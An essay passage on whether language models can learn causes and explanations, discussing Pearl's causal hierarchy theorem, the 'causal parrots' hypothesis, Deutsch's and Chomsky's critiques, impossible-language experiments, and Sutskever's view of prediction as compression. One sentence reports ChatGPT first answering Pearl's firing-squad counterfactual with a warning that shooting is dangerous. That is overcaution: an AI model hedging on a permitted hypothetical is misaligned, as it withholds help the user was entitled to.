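Experiments can reveal the effects of interventions but still leave counterfactual questions open. Let X be 1 if a patient gets a treatment and 0 otherwise, let Y be 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, and let U be the patient's type, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one world, Y = U, so patients of type 1 survive and patients of type 0 die, whether or not they are treated. In another, Y = X xor U, so patients of type 0 survive only if treated and patients of type 1 survive only if untreated. In both worlds, half of patients survive with the treatment and half survive without it, so a randomized trial that doesn't record type cannot show whether a treated patient who survived would have died without the treatment.

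| Type of patient | Y = U | Y = X xor U |
|---|---|---|
| U = 0 (half of patients) | Dies with or without treatment | Survives only with treatment |
| U = 1 (half of patients) | Survives with or without treatment | Survives only without treatment |

In both worlds, half of the patients survive if everyone gets the treatment, and half survive if nobody does, so a perfect randomised trial of any size would find no average effect. The treatment does nothing when Y = U, but when Y = X xor U, it saves half of the patients and kills the other half.

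Now suppose that a patient took the treatment and died. To work out what would have happened without it, we infer U from the facts, change X, and recalculate Y. If Y = U, then U must have been 0, and the patient would have died anyway. If Y = X xor U, then U must have been 1, and the patient would have lived without the treatment. When people ask why somebody died, they usually mean this kind of question, and a court might have to decide it.

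If the illness were a recurring headache, a doctor could find out a patient's type by treating the patient on some days and not on others, assuming the type never changed. But nobody can repeat the experiment on someone who has died.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the two examples are typical. In their terms, a higher level "collapses" into a lower one, relative to a given causal model, if every model that agrees with it on all the lower-level facts also agrees with it on all the higher-level ones. If the level of interventions collapsed into the level of observations, we could learn every effect of every action by watching. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that the set of causal models in which any such collapse occurs has measure zero.

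"Almost never" here means "with measure zero." A number picked at random between 0 and 1 could be exactly one half, but the probability of that is zero. Similarly, if we drew a causal model at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models, the probability that its levels collapse would be zero.

Observations alone never determine the effects of every possible intervention. Whenever some observable variables depend on one another, we can construct a rival model in which a single hidden variable sets all of them and none affects any other. This model fits the observations exactly but implies different results for interventions. When no variable depends on another, we can instead add an influence that leaves no trace in the observations. Experiments, however, can sometimes determine every counterfactual. For example, if Y always equals whatever value we give X, experiments show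 what would have happened had X been different. Nature and engineers may produce such mechanisms more often than a random draw would, so "probability zero" is not a forecast of how often we will meet them.

The theorem is also about whole levels, so it implies that observations leave some causal questions open in any system, but not necessarily all of them. With that qualification, Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that answering questions at one level requires knowledge from that level or a higher one, and that no amount of data or computing power can replace that knowledge. If LLMs learn only from observations, making them larger will never get them past this limit.

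### How people climb anyway

Scientists infer causes from observations by adding assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues say in a footnote that their theorem does not show causal inference to be impossible in general, and they devote much of their chapter to methods that work. The need for assumptions is widely accepted outside Pearl's group. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe the whole field as requiring assumptions beyond those needed to analyze associations alone.

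The most common method is to adjust for a common cause. Suppose we have records of the air pressure as well as the barometer and the weather, and we assume that pressure is the only thing that affects both. For each level of pressure, we then look up how often storms followed a high-risk reading, and we weight the results by how often that pressure occurs:

P(storm | do(high risk)) = Σ P(storm | high risk, pressure) × P(pressure).

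In the pressure model this gives 0.875 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.5, the right answer, without moving the barometer. The calculation uses only observations, but the decision to adjust for pressure comes from a causal diagram. Pearl also devised the do-calculus, three rules for working out which effects follow from a given diagram and set of data. Other researchers later proved the rules complete, meaning that if an effect follows, some sequence of the rules will derive it.

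Other assumptions let researchers recover part or all of the diagram itself. One of them, "faithfulness", is that variables never look independent just because several influences cancel out exactly. Others fix the form of the mechanisms. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, note that observations alone can identify the model if every effect is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise that does not follow a bell curve, and there are no hidden common causes. Roughly, this works because when we fit such data in the wrong direction, the leftover errors still depend on the supposed cause.

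Data cannot always confirm the assumptions. Ibeling and Icard prove that no statistical test could verify any assumption that generally lets us infer counterfactuals from experiments. The result holds even if we know the time order of all the variables. Time order does not settle the barometer case either, because the needle moves before the storm in both the needle model and the pressure model.

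Pearl is comfortable relying on judgement about causes. He says we are sure that the rooster's crow does not make the sun rise, although nobody has done the experiment. In his view, a few judgements that people can understand and defend can save a great deal of computation. He does not rule out a machine having such judgements, but says it must get them from somewhere.

### What Pearl says about language models

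In *The Book of Why* (2018), Pearl and Dana Mackenzie placed all machine learning on the lowest rung of the ladder of causation. Pearl later dismissed large models on social media as "castles in the air". After ChatGPT began to answer causal questions, he told Mackenzie in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023) that he had had to reconsider his proof, because he had not taken into account that the training text might contain causal information from the ladder's second and third levels. The ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore", he said. He compared the model to a pupil whose teachers never did an experiment and learned everything from books, and added that "you can learn a lot of causal information from books".

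Pearl puts it more carefully in the Peterman Pod interview. He says LLMs do not violate the ladder of causation because they draw on what doctors wrote after interpreting data about smokers and non-smokers, not on the data itself. They summarise world models that other people built. The two statements are compatible. The theorem still holds, but it does not apply as simply as he once supposed.

Pearl has not concluded that LLMs understand causes. In his favourite test, a captain signals, two riflemen fire and a prisoner dies. Pearl asks whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire. ChatGPT first warned him that shooting people is dangerous. After several prompts, it gave what he called an A+ answer, that the second rifleman's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway. But Pearl told Mackenzie that the system had no causal model of its own, and that someone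 posing a problem with the same structure about vaccination would have to start prompting from scratch. In *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence*, he told Molak that LLMs work with a "salad" of associations among the causal models of many authors, and that he did not know how the salad works.

Pearl's doubt about the vaccination problem concerns what one generation of models could do, and no theorem supports it. If later models apply the lesson of the firing squad to vaccination without help, this part of his argument fails. His description of LLMs as summarising other people's models also leaves open how good a summary can be. A student who has learned about weather only by reading a hundred textbooks has only other people's models to draw on, but may still be able to answer questions that none of the books cover.

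### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) state the idea that LLMs copy causal knowledge as a formal hypothesis. They start from what they call a loophole in the causal hierarchy theorem, which is that the causal assumptions it requires might be present in the observational data. In their example, a researcher could use altitude and temperature measurements from many cities and mountains, along with assumptions, to infer that height makes the air colder. An LLM can pick up the same fact from an encyclopedia article that states it.

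"Causal Parrots" introduces a "meta" causal model, whose variables are causal facts about some other system. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79. These figures alone don't show whether handing out chocolate would produce more laureates, but someone who has read that national wealth explains both can tell that it would not. That person has learned the effect of an intervention by observing only a sentence about causes.

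Zečević and colleagues conjecture that when an LLM answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the relevant fact was in its training data and giving that fact in reply minimised its training error. On this view LLMs are "causal parrots", which repeat causal claims without having causal knowledge. This would explain why their answers are uneven, since text contains false causal claims as well as true ones.

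The paper's abstract states that LLMs "cannot be causal", but the body makes a weaker claim. Proving the conjecture would require identifying the process that put the causal facts into the training data, showing that those facts are the answers with the lowest training error, and showing that LLMs give them. The paper calls the first two tasks infeasible or at least extremely difficult, and tests only the third.

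Some of their own results fit the conjecture poorly. They asked 20 questions such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C, with chains of up to ten letters. GPT-3 (2020) got 45% right, and 100% after seeing a few worked examples. GPT-4 (2023) got 100% without examples, though the questions may have been in its training data. With examples, GPT-4 also got every chain right when the letters were replaced with invented words such as "quab" and "blaong", which have no causal facts to look up in an encyclopedia. A defender of the conjecture can reply that the models had learned the pattern of such arguments from text, or were imitating the examples. But a system that applies a general pattern of causal inference to new material is doing more than reciting facts. If the conjecture is widened to count that as parroting too, it no longer clearly distinguishes parroting from what people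 do.

Zečević and colleagues also argue that LLMs are not causal models because their design contains no equations for causal mechanisms. The design does lack them, but training could still produce weights that carry out equivalent calculations, and researchers have to look inside a trained model to find out. Zečević and colleagues suggest that learning from measurements is understanding, while reading the article is not. That standard would exclude many people who can explain why a mountain pass might be icy when the valley is not, since few people have measured how temperature falls with altitude.

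### What the theorem rules out

The causal hierarchy theorem shows that a learner who makes no causal assumptions can almost never work out all the effects of interventions in a system from observational data alone, or all its counterfactuals from observational and experimental data. An LLM's situation differs in several ways from the one the theorem describes.

Text can report interventions as well as observations. A table of barometer readings and storms is passive data, but the sentence "I jammed the needle and the storm came anyway" reports an intervention. Clinical trials, repair manuals and discussions of software bugs contain many such reports. The reports can be wrong, and they cover some subjects far better than others, but they are the second-level and third-level information that the theorem requires.

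Text *is* passive data about how people come to write what they write, and the theorem still applies there. Suppose a model learns to continue the logbooks of honest weather observers. After an observer writes "high risk", the next entry is likely to record a storm. If a prankster types "high risk" into the log, the weather does not change, so a model that treats the two cases alike will forecast badly. To tell them apart, it would need information about pranks or about how logbooks are written.

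Like all learners, LLMs also learn with assumptions, because the design of a network and the way gradient descent adjusts it make some patterns easier to learn than others. These tendencies are not guaranteed to favour true causal models, but the theorem does not rule out that they do. The theorem applies equally to human scientists, who get past it using experiments, what others have told them and, in Pearl's view, an innate template for causal models.

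Later training also lets the model make its own interventions. Pearl accepts that reinforcement learning gives a machine data about interventions, and told Mackenzie that this lifts it to "level one and three-fourths". He did not put it at level two because, he said, such a machine can infer nothing about a move it has not tried, or about the joint effect of two actions it has tried only separately. This is too strong as a general claim, since chess programs trained this way routinely evaluate moves in positions they have never encountered. But his underlying point is mathematically correct, because the results of trying two actions separately do not by themselves determine what the actions do together.

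So the theorem does not establish that LLMs cannot learn causes. The sceptical premise also requires that models cannot use the causal statements they read to handle new cases, and testing that claim takes experiments on what models learn from text. Other theorems bear on the separate question of whether general competence requires a causal model at all.

Pearl proposes testing whether an LLM can be an "automated scientist" without the articles it has read. The system would get raw data about patients, smoking and cancer, and could choose some experiments. He thinks that today's LLMs would fail this test, and that LLMs alone will therefore not lead to AGI. Allowing experiments makes the test fair in one respect, because, as he says, an LLM with only passive data would face the same difficulty as people do. Taking away everything it has read is less fair, because a human epidemiologist would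 also do poorly without years of textbooks and a lifetime of handling objects. A better test would let the system keep its general knowledge and ask it to explain a phenomenon that nobody has explained.

Pearl is much more hopeful about combining LLMs with causal methods. He thinks a system with an LLM's skill at extracting patterns from limited data and his own calculus for interventions and counterfactuals could reach AGI, and he sees no impediment to building one. An LLM that can write and run programs already has access to software for causal inference. If it learned when to use that software and which assumptions to give it, it would come close to the hybrid Pearl describes, even though its core was first trained to predict the next token.

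## The argument that explanations must be invented

Pearl's argument is about a learner who has several possible causal models and lacks the data to choose between them. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found quantum computing, argues that somebody must first think of the models. Weather records can count against a theory of storms, but they do not contain the idea of air pressure. In Deutsch's view, people get explanations by inventing them, and a machine that cannot do this is not generally intelligent, however well it predicts.

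### Guessing and criticising

Deutsch takes his theory of knowledge from the philosopher Karl Popper. In this theory, scientists notice a problem, guess at an explanation, and then use experiments or arguments to look for faults in the guess. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch extends this to all human learning, including how children learn language. For example, someone who watches another person cut a groove in wood and gather dry kindling can copy this usefully only by guessing what each action is for.

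Most guesses are wrong, so a learner also needs a way to correct them. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities, is one way, but Deutsch thinks it cannot do the whole job. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the rule is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Bayes' rule can raise or lower the probability of a hypothesis already under consideration, but cannot supply a new one. Suppose a forecaster considers only two possibilities, that barometer needles cause storms and that needles and storms are unrelated. After a year of records, the forecaster will be nearly certain that needles cause storms, without ever having considered air pressure.

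In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. He relies on the result that any universal computer can do every calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, and he holds that the brain is such a computer. He thinks an AGI would also be a universal explainer, so adding skills to a program one at a time doesn't bring it closer to being an AGI. This standard is stricter than any based on economic work or test scores, and it makes the first premise of the sceptical argument true by definition.

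### Explanations that are hard to vary

Since people can invent endless explanations for anything, Deutsch needs a way to tell good ones from bad. In an interview for Sana's podcast, *The beginning of infinity*, he gives the example of someone asking whether we are all a dream inside a giant cabbage. He says there are too many such possibilities and no criterion for judging between them. His book proposes that a good explanation is *hard to vary*, meaning that nobody can change its details without spoiling its account of the facts.

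Deutsch's main example is the seasons. In a Greek myth, Hades, the god of the underworld, kidnaps Persephone and makes her eat a magic seed that forces her to return to him every year. While she is away, her mother Demeter grieves and makes the world cold. The myth accounts for winter, but so would many others. Deutsch makes up a version in which Persephone escapes and returns each spring for revenge, blowing cool air into the underworld and driving its hot air up to the surface. Nothing about the seasons favours one version over the other.

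The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis leans by about 23.4 degrees and keeps pointing the same way as the Earth goes round the Sun. At 50 degrees north, the midday Sun stands about 63 degrees above the horizon in late June and 17 degrees in late December. Ignoring the atmosphere, level ground there gets about three times as much midday sunlight in June, and the days are longer too. The tilt also means that the southern hemisphere must have winter when the north has summer. If the Greeks had learned that Australia has its summer in December, they could have kept the myth by saying that Demeter chills only the places near her. An astronomer who found that both hemispheres had summer at the same time would have had to give up the tilt as the cause of the seasons.

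A farmer could predict next winter equally well from the myth or from the tilt of the Earth's axis, so a long record of successful forecasts in Greece would not have shown which was right. A simple explanation can still be easy to vary, since "the gods did it" is short but fits any outcome. To test whether an LLM treats a good explanation as hard to vary, we could tell it, falsely, that Australia has its summer in July and ask why. It would be using the explanation properly if it objected that the claim conflicts with the tilt, and treating it like a myth if it adjusted its account of the tilt to fit. The seasons are so familiar, though, that a less common example would be a better test.

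### What Altman asked Deutsch

In September 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Deutsch what would change his mind. Altman imagined that a future GPT-8 had worked out quantum gravity, the long-sought theory that would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics. The model could also tell the story of how it did so, including what problems it was thinking about and why it chose to work on them, though it still "just looked like a language model output". Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* reports that Deutsch agreed this would show general intelligence.

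Deutsch cares about the story as much as the theory. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports him saying that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations rather than turning motivations into actions or prompts into output. He had made a similar point about chess in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. Programmers improved chess engines by narrowing their search to moves that lead towards winning. An AGI could also learn to win, but it could instead refuse to play, look for the most interesting move or invent a different game.

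Deutsch links the freedom to choose problems to explanation because finding a good problem is often a large part of solving it. Physicists had long known that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate in a vacuum, and Einstein made progress partly because he thought this needed a deeper explanation. A system that worked only on the questions it received would miss such problems. But the demand goes too far if it means that answering somebody else's question never counts as explaining, since a doctoral student whose supervisor chose the topic can still discover why something happens. Choosing problems is better evidence that a thinker is independent than that it understands its answers.

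Altman's test would also be hard to apply. A model could make up a convincing story about its own reasoning, as people sometimes do, so we would want to compare the story with records of its work. Physicists might need decades to find an experiment that could check a theory of quantum gravity. Windows Central points out that solving quantum gravity would not give a model the mastery of many subjects that several definitions of AGI require. Still, Deutsch's answer matters because it means he doesn't think being a language model disqualifies a system from general intelligence.

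### Chomsky on describing and explaining

The linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull also hold that intelligence depends on conjecture and criticism. Their *New York Times* essay *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023) uses the example of someone letting go of an apple. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall and that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. They argue that machine learning only describes and predicts, and "does not posit any causal mechanisms or physical laws".

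Chomsky and colleagues also draw on Popper's argument that scientists want powerful and improbable theories rather than probable ones. A theory with stronger claims can be wrong in more ways. The statement "an apple will fall or it will not" is certain to be true but useless. Einstein's claim that mass bends space-time was very risky, but it explains why apples fall. They conclude that programs that work with probabilities will produce only superficial predictions.

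This argument confuses the probability that a theory is true with the probability that a piece of text comes next, which is what an LLM estimates. After "Einstein proposed that gravity is", a good model gives a high probability to a statement of Einstein's theory, however improbable the theory looked in 1915. Popper's point would count against a system that always chose the safest theory, but next-token prediction doesn't require a model to do that.

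The apple example has a similar weakness. Current LLMs can easily write the sentence about what would have happened without gravity, so the objection must be that they do not understand it. Chomsky and colleagues infer this from how the systems learn. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reject this kind of inference in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to critics of their work on language models. They compare it to concluding that people can represent only patterns of sound because they learn language by hearing it. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular network has learned causes or grammar.

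### Languages that people cannot learn

One of the essay's claims is much easier to test. Chomsky and colleagues say LLMs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility", but that people are born with a universal grammar that limits which languages they can learn. English, for example, turns "The man who is tall is happy" into a question by moving the main verb, giving "Is the man who is tall happy?" This rule depends on the structure of the sentence, and many linguists think no human language could have a rule that depended on counting words instead, such as "move the fourth word to the front".

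Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim by altering a collection of English texts. They shuffled the words in some versions, reversed them in others, and in others moved the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural four words later. They then trained small GPT-2 models from scratch five times on each version and measured perplexity on new sentences. The models learned ordinary English best and randomly shuffled English worst. The gaps were small for reversed sentences and for the moved marker. The models did learn to place the marker four words later, though less well than they learned its ordinary position.

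In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue that these results support Chomsky. Any learner would find the shuffled languages harder, because random shuffles leave no word order to learn, and shuffles that follow a different rule for each sentence length amount to many languages at once. They give more weight to the finding that models learn several other impossible languages almost as easily as English.

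Results from more languages also weaken the case that models share human preferences. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and on altered versions of each. The real language was easier to learn in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. In most of the languages, the models did better on average with fully reversed sentences. Ziv and colleagues split text into tokens differently and used different training settings from Kallini and colleagues, and they accept that these choices could have affected the result. If so, whether a model appears to learn human languages more easily may depend on fairly minor technical decisions.

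Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested larger models in *Scaling Makes It Possible*. The table gives the increase in perplexity on each altered version of English over the matching unaltered version.

| Change to English | GPT-2, over 100 million parameters | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random order for every sentence | 83.9% | 39.3% |
| A fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 17.0% |
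| Part of each sentence reversed | 9.9% | 2.9% |
| Verb marker four words late | 32.9% | 1.2% |

The larger model nearly closes the gap for partial reversal and the counting rule. But Jia and colleagues started from large models that had already learned ordinary language, so they were partly testing whether a model that knows English can learn a code based on it. People can do that too, as children learn Pig Latin. Larger models seem to be better at learning unnatural rules, but the random order has no rule to learn, and its gap grew slightly with size within the Qwen2.5 family.

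So "equal facility" is wrong for heavily scrambled languages but close to right for some languages with simple unnatural rules. We also know less about how humans learn such languages than the essay suggests. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, note that adults in experiments with artificial languages already know a real one, and that raising children on impossible languages would be deeply unethical.

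The results matter for linguistics, but they provide little evidence about whether LLMs can explain things. A physicist who can learn both Aristotle's and Newton's theories of motion is no worse for it, provided she can tell which is right. Chomsky and colleagues treat built-in limits on what we can learn and conjecture as a source of human intelligence, whereas Deutsch holds that the whole space of ideas must be open to an AGI. By his standard, a system's ability to learn languages that no human could would even count in its favour.

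### Flying machines and cultural technology

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that new theories often conflict with the evidence available at the time, so a system that learns from past data should reject them. Their main example is powered flight. Around 1900 many respected scientists, including Lord Kelvin, thought heavier-than-air flying machines would not work, and they could point to a long list of failures. In October 1903 a *New York Times* editorial guessed that success might take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew that December. Felin and Holweg say the brothers had a theory of which problems they needed to solve (lift, propulsion and steering) and used it to choose their experiments.

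The example shows how theories guide the search for data. When the brothers' gliders produced less lift than published figures predicted, they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 wing shapes. But there was already evidence that flight was possible, since birds fly and the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made around 2,000 glides before his death in 1896. The sceptics were wrong to treat the failure of particular machines as evidence against all flying machines. An LLM trained on everything written by 1900 would have learned from Lilienthal as well as from Kelvin. It might well have repeated the majority's doubts if asked for a forecast, but it might have done better if asked to find the strongest case for flight and an experiment to test it. Felin and Holweg's argument does not show that it would fail at that task.

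In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy distinguish passing on knowledge from discovering it. They compare LLMs to writing, print and libraries, which are cultural technologies that let people use what others have learned. Children, by contrast, discover new things by acting on the world and checking what happens. In one experiment, people and LLMs had to choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. The ruler is more closely associated with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Children and adults usually chose well in problems like this. The LLMs did worse overall, though GPT-4 came closest to the children.

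These models date from 2023, and the paper's subtitle says that they cannot do what children do "(Yet)", so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The comparison with libraries is still a useful warning that a good answer from an LLM may be someone else's discovery. But the comparison is limited, because a library cannot combine two of its books to answer a question that neither covers, or run a program to test the answer.

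### Whether trying many candidates is enough

An LLM can give a different answer each time it receives the same question. Developers can therefore ask it for thousands of candidate solutions, use a computer program or an experiment to reject the bad ones, and ask for improvements to the rest. This looks a lot like conjecture and criticism. If each attempt had one chance in 1,000 of being right, independently of the others, 5,000 attempts would include at least one right answer with a probability of

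1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

For an LLM to produce new explanations, it has to make good new ideas likely enough for a search to find them, and something has to recognise them. LLMs typically give every possible next token some probability, however small, so they could in principle produce any explanation that someone could write down. A machine that types letters at random could too, but it would take far too long to be useful. Deutsch's point about Bayesian updating does not settle whether an LLM can do better, because an LLM isn't limited to a short list of hypotheses that somebody wrote down in advance.

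Deutsch's stronger objection is that the search for understanding has no predetermined objective. Programs that generate and test candidates usually have a fixed goal, such as winning at chess or finding a proof that a computer will accept. Deutsch agrees that seeking understanding is a search in the broadest sense, but says that people also invent and revise their objectives along the way. The history of astronomy partly supports him. Johannes Kepler tried one curve after another for the orbit of Mars until an ellipse matched the observations, so a fixed goal was enough to find an excellent description. But explaining why planets follow ellipses took Newton's theory of gravitation, which a better-fitting curve would not have supplied.

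But LLMs are not confined to fixed checks. They can also produce written criticisms of an explanation, suggestions for new experiments or arguments that a test measures the wrong thing, and another model can produce criticisms of those criticisms. These criticisms may be poor, or may only repeat what people have said about similar ideas. That is a reason to judge such systems by what they produce, including the discoveries that developers already claim for them, rather than by how they work.

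### Impossible, or not yet understood

Deutsch's theory implies that a computer program could be an AGI. He told Sana that brains, chess engines and LLMs are the same at the level of hardware and differ only in their programs. He said "we don't understand even in principle" the program for an AGI, and he sees no sign that this is about to change. In the essay *Creative blocks* he says that nobody can specify what distinguishes human brains, though programmers can specify everything else a program does. He expects the breakthrough to be a theory of what general intelligence is, which somebody will then turn into a program.

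Taken alone, this is an argument from ignorance. If nobody knows how creativity works, nobody can be confident that training an LLM will produce it, but nobody can rule it out by examining the training method either. People have often made things work before they could explain them, as brewers did when they used yeast for thousands of years without knowing that it was alive. Deutsch's answer to Altman seems to allow for this too, since someone might build a GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity before anyone had a theory of general intelligence.

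Deutsch also makes the stronger claim that the direction of LLM progress is "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to AGI, although he finds LLMs very useful and told Sana that they may have doubled his writing speed. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* argues that training a program to meet a testable objective narrows what it can think, while an AGI must be free to think anything. This may hold for a chess engine, but it is less convincing for systems that learn from text on nearly every subject, because a narrow training objective can still produce broad abilities. For example, evolution selected our ancestors only for leaving descendants, yet people now choose to study quantum gravity or to have no children.

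Deutsch's account of how human creativity evolved makes the stronger claim even harder to defend. He thinks creativity evolved because it helped people copy one another's complex behaviour, which they could only do by guessing the reasons behind it. He rejects the idea that it evolved because it helped people innovate, since they hardly did so for hundreds of thousands of years. On this account, pressure to imitate well produced minds that can explain. Next-token prediction also puts pressure on a system to imitate what people do, at least in writing.

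Deutsch could reply that LLMs imitate differently from children, using far more examples, so they never need to guess at reasons. He would then have to show that this method is good enough to predict what people write, even about situations the training text doesn't cover.

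## The argument that good prediction requires understanding

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, thinks that a system cannot predict people's writing really well without understanding what led them to write it. "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023, in a passage transcribed in New Savanna's *How far can next-token prediction take us?* (2024). Sutskever accepts that such a system works with statistics, but he argues that compressing them requires finding out what in the world produces them.

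### The last page of a detective novel

Sutskever says that the better a network predicts the next word, the more it understands the text, which he calls "a projection of the world". He gave his best-known example in a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang the day after GPT-4's release, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). A detective novel has a complicated plot, many characters and scattered clues. On the last page, the detective is about to name the culprit, and the model has to predict the next word. If it has learned only that a name usually comes next, it can do little better than spread its probability over the characters. To do better, it seems to need to keep track of who had a motive, who was in the house and which witness lied.

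Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a related example on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book warning of the dangers of advanced AI. In *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a student asks a physics professor a question. The professor thinks in silence before answering, so the transcript goes straight from the question to the answer. To predict a new answer the first time it appeared, a model would need to know what the professor knows about physics and how the professor would apply it. It would therefore have to reason about physics at least as well as the professor does.

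The argument depends on the answers being new, because a model could predict an old answer from memory, just as it could name the culprit in a famous novel after reading a review. For new answers the reasoning is hard to fault, but it describes what a successful predictor would have to be able to do, and training may not produce one. The transcript leaves out the professor's thinking, which is the part the model most needs to learn. The small models trained to determine whether a string of bits had an odd number of ones faced the same difficulty, because most of their examples gave only the answer.

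Sutskever's early evidence was more modest. In 2017 his colleague Alec Radford trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, according to The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*. The network had no labels showing which reviews were favourable, but Sutskever recalls that one of its artificial neurons came to track whether the reviewer was pleased. A reviewer's mood is one of the causes of the review, so the network had learned part of the process that produced the text. This part was easy to learn, though, because mood affects word choice throughout a review, whereas the culprit's identity may affect only a few words in a novel.

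He also argued to Patel that prediction could let a model surpass the people it learns from. If a model has learned how people's thoughts and characters lead to what they write, someone could ask it what an exceptionally wise person would say, even if no such person exists. He expected this to work "to a pretty decent degree". The prediction argument does not establish this further claim, because there is no text to show whether the model's idea of an exceptionally wise answer is right.

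### Hinton's case from the meaning of words

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, reaches a similar conclusion from how the networks represent words. In the Nobel Prize interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, he said he hoped the award would make him more credible "when I say these things really do understand what they're saying".

*Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities* (Buntz, 2024) reports Hinton's reasons for thinking that good prediction requires understanding. Older autocomplete programs counted phrases. If "fish and" was usually followed by "chips" in the stored text, the program suggested "chips". An LLM instead turns each word into a long list of numbers, which Hinton calls features. The features of the words in a sentence affect one another, layer by layer, and the model uses the result to predict the features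 of the next word. When the phrase "haddock and" appears in neither program's text, the older program has nothing to count, but the LLM can still suggest "chips" if it has learned from other sentences that haddock and fish have similar features.

Hinton built a tiny language model in 1985, with about 1,000 adjustable weights and 100 training examples, as a theory of how people learn what words mean. It combined two ideas that had seemed incompatible. The first is that a word's meaning is a set of features, so "lion" and "tiger" are close in meaning because both are large, feline and carnivorous. The second is that a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. Hinton's model learned the features by using them to predict the relations. He has since compared words to Lego blocks with a hundred dimensions that change shape to fit their neighbours, and says that LLMs understand English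 "pretty much the same way we do", according to Hg's *How will AI change the world?*.

This is a good reply to the claim that LLMs only paste together stored text. It is weaker evidence that they understand why things happen, because a system could know that "haddock" and "cod" behave alike in sentences without knowing why fish stocks collapse. Hinton's claim that people understand language in the same way also rests largely on his view that rival theories, which supposed that we use symbolic rules, never worked. In Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* in 2026, he went further and said he believes chatbots are conscious, but his account of features doesn't depend on that.

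### Prediction as compression

Sutskever told Huang that training a model to predict text compresses the text in "a real mathematical sense". To see how, imagine that a sender and a receiver run copies of the same model. Before each token, both copies compute the same probabilities, so the two people can use short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones. The ideal code for a token with probability p has

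−log₂ p bits.

In the earlier forecast of "a storm tonight", the tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so their codes take 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits, which is also the model's total loss on those tokens. When the probabilities aren't powers of 1/2, arithmetic coding can encode the whole text as a single number, using at most about two bits more than the total loss. Lowering the loss is therefore the same task as shortening the code.

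The receiver also needs the model, which can be very large. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 570 gigabytes of text, by Pietsch's figures. At two bytes each, its parameters would fill 350 gigabytes, so sending them along with the code would save much less space than the loss suggests. The sender can avoid sending them if both people start with the same untrained network and train it in the same way on each piece of text once the receiver has decoded it. The total amount sent is then the training program plus the sum of the losses over the whole run. Under this scheme, memorising a sentence saves nothing unless something like it comes up again, while learning a general rule saves bits on every later sentence to which the rule applies.

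Addition shows how much a rule can save. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99. The answers run from 0 to 198, so each fits into 8 bits, and a table of all of them in a fixed order takes 80,000 bits. The alternative is a procedure:

*Add the units. If they make 10 or more, keep the last digit and carry 1. Then add the tens and anything carried.*

These instructions have 112 characters, or 896 bits at 8 bits per character. Following them also requires adding single digits, which takes a table of 100 sums at 5 bits each. The total is 1,396 bits, less than a fiftieth of the full table. For numbers up to 999, the full table would need a million entries, while the procedure would only repeat the step for another column.

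A network that couldn't store the whole table, or had seen only some of the sums, could predict the rest only by finding something like the procedure. This is the best reason to expect prediction to lead to understanding, since much of what people write about follows from a few principles. But some knowledge doesn't follow from any rule. Nobody can work out the capital of Australia from the capitals of other countries, so a model has to store it. Good compression therefore takes both rules and memory, and the total code length doesn't show which of them produced a given answer.

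### Finding the words that make a difference

Compression explains why a model would benefit from finding rules, but not how it could find them in text. Pietsch thinks LLMs find them in much the same way experimenters do. He points out that LLMs do not use Pearl's calculus and that their training does not resemble the bold guessing that Popper and Deutsch describe. Gradient descent changes a model slightly in response to each batch of text, whereas Popper's scientist throws out a refuted theory and invents another.

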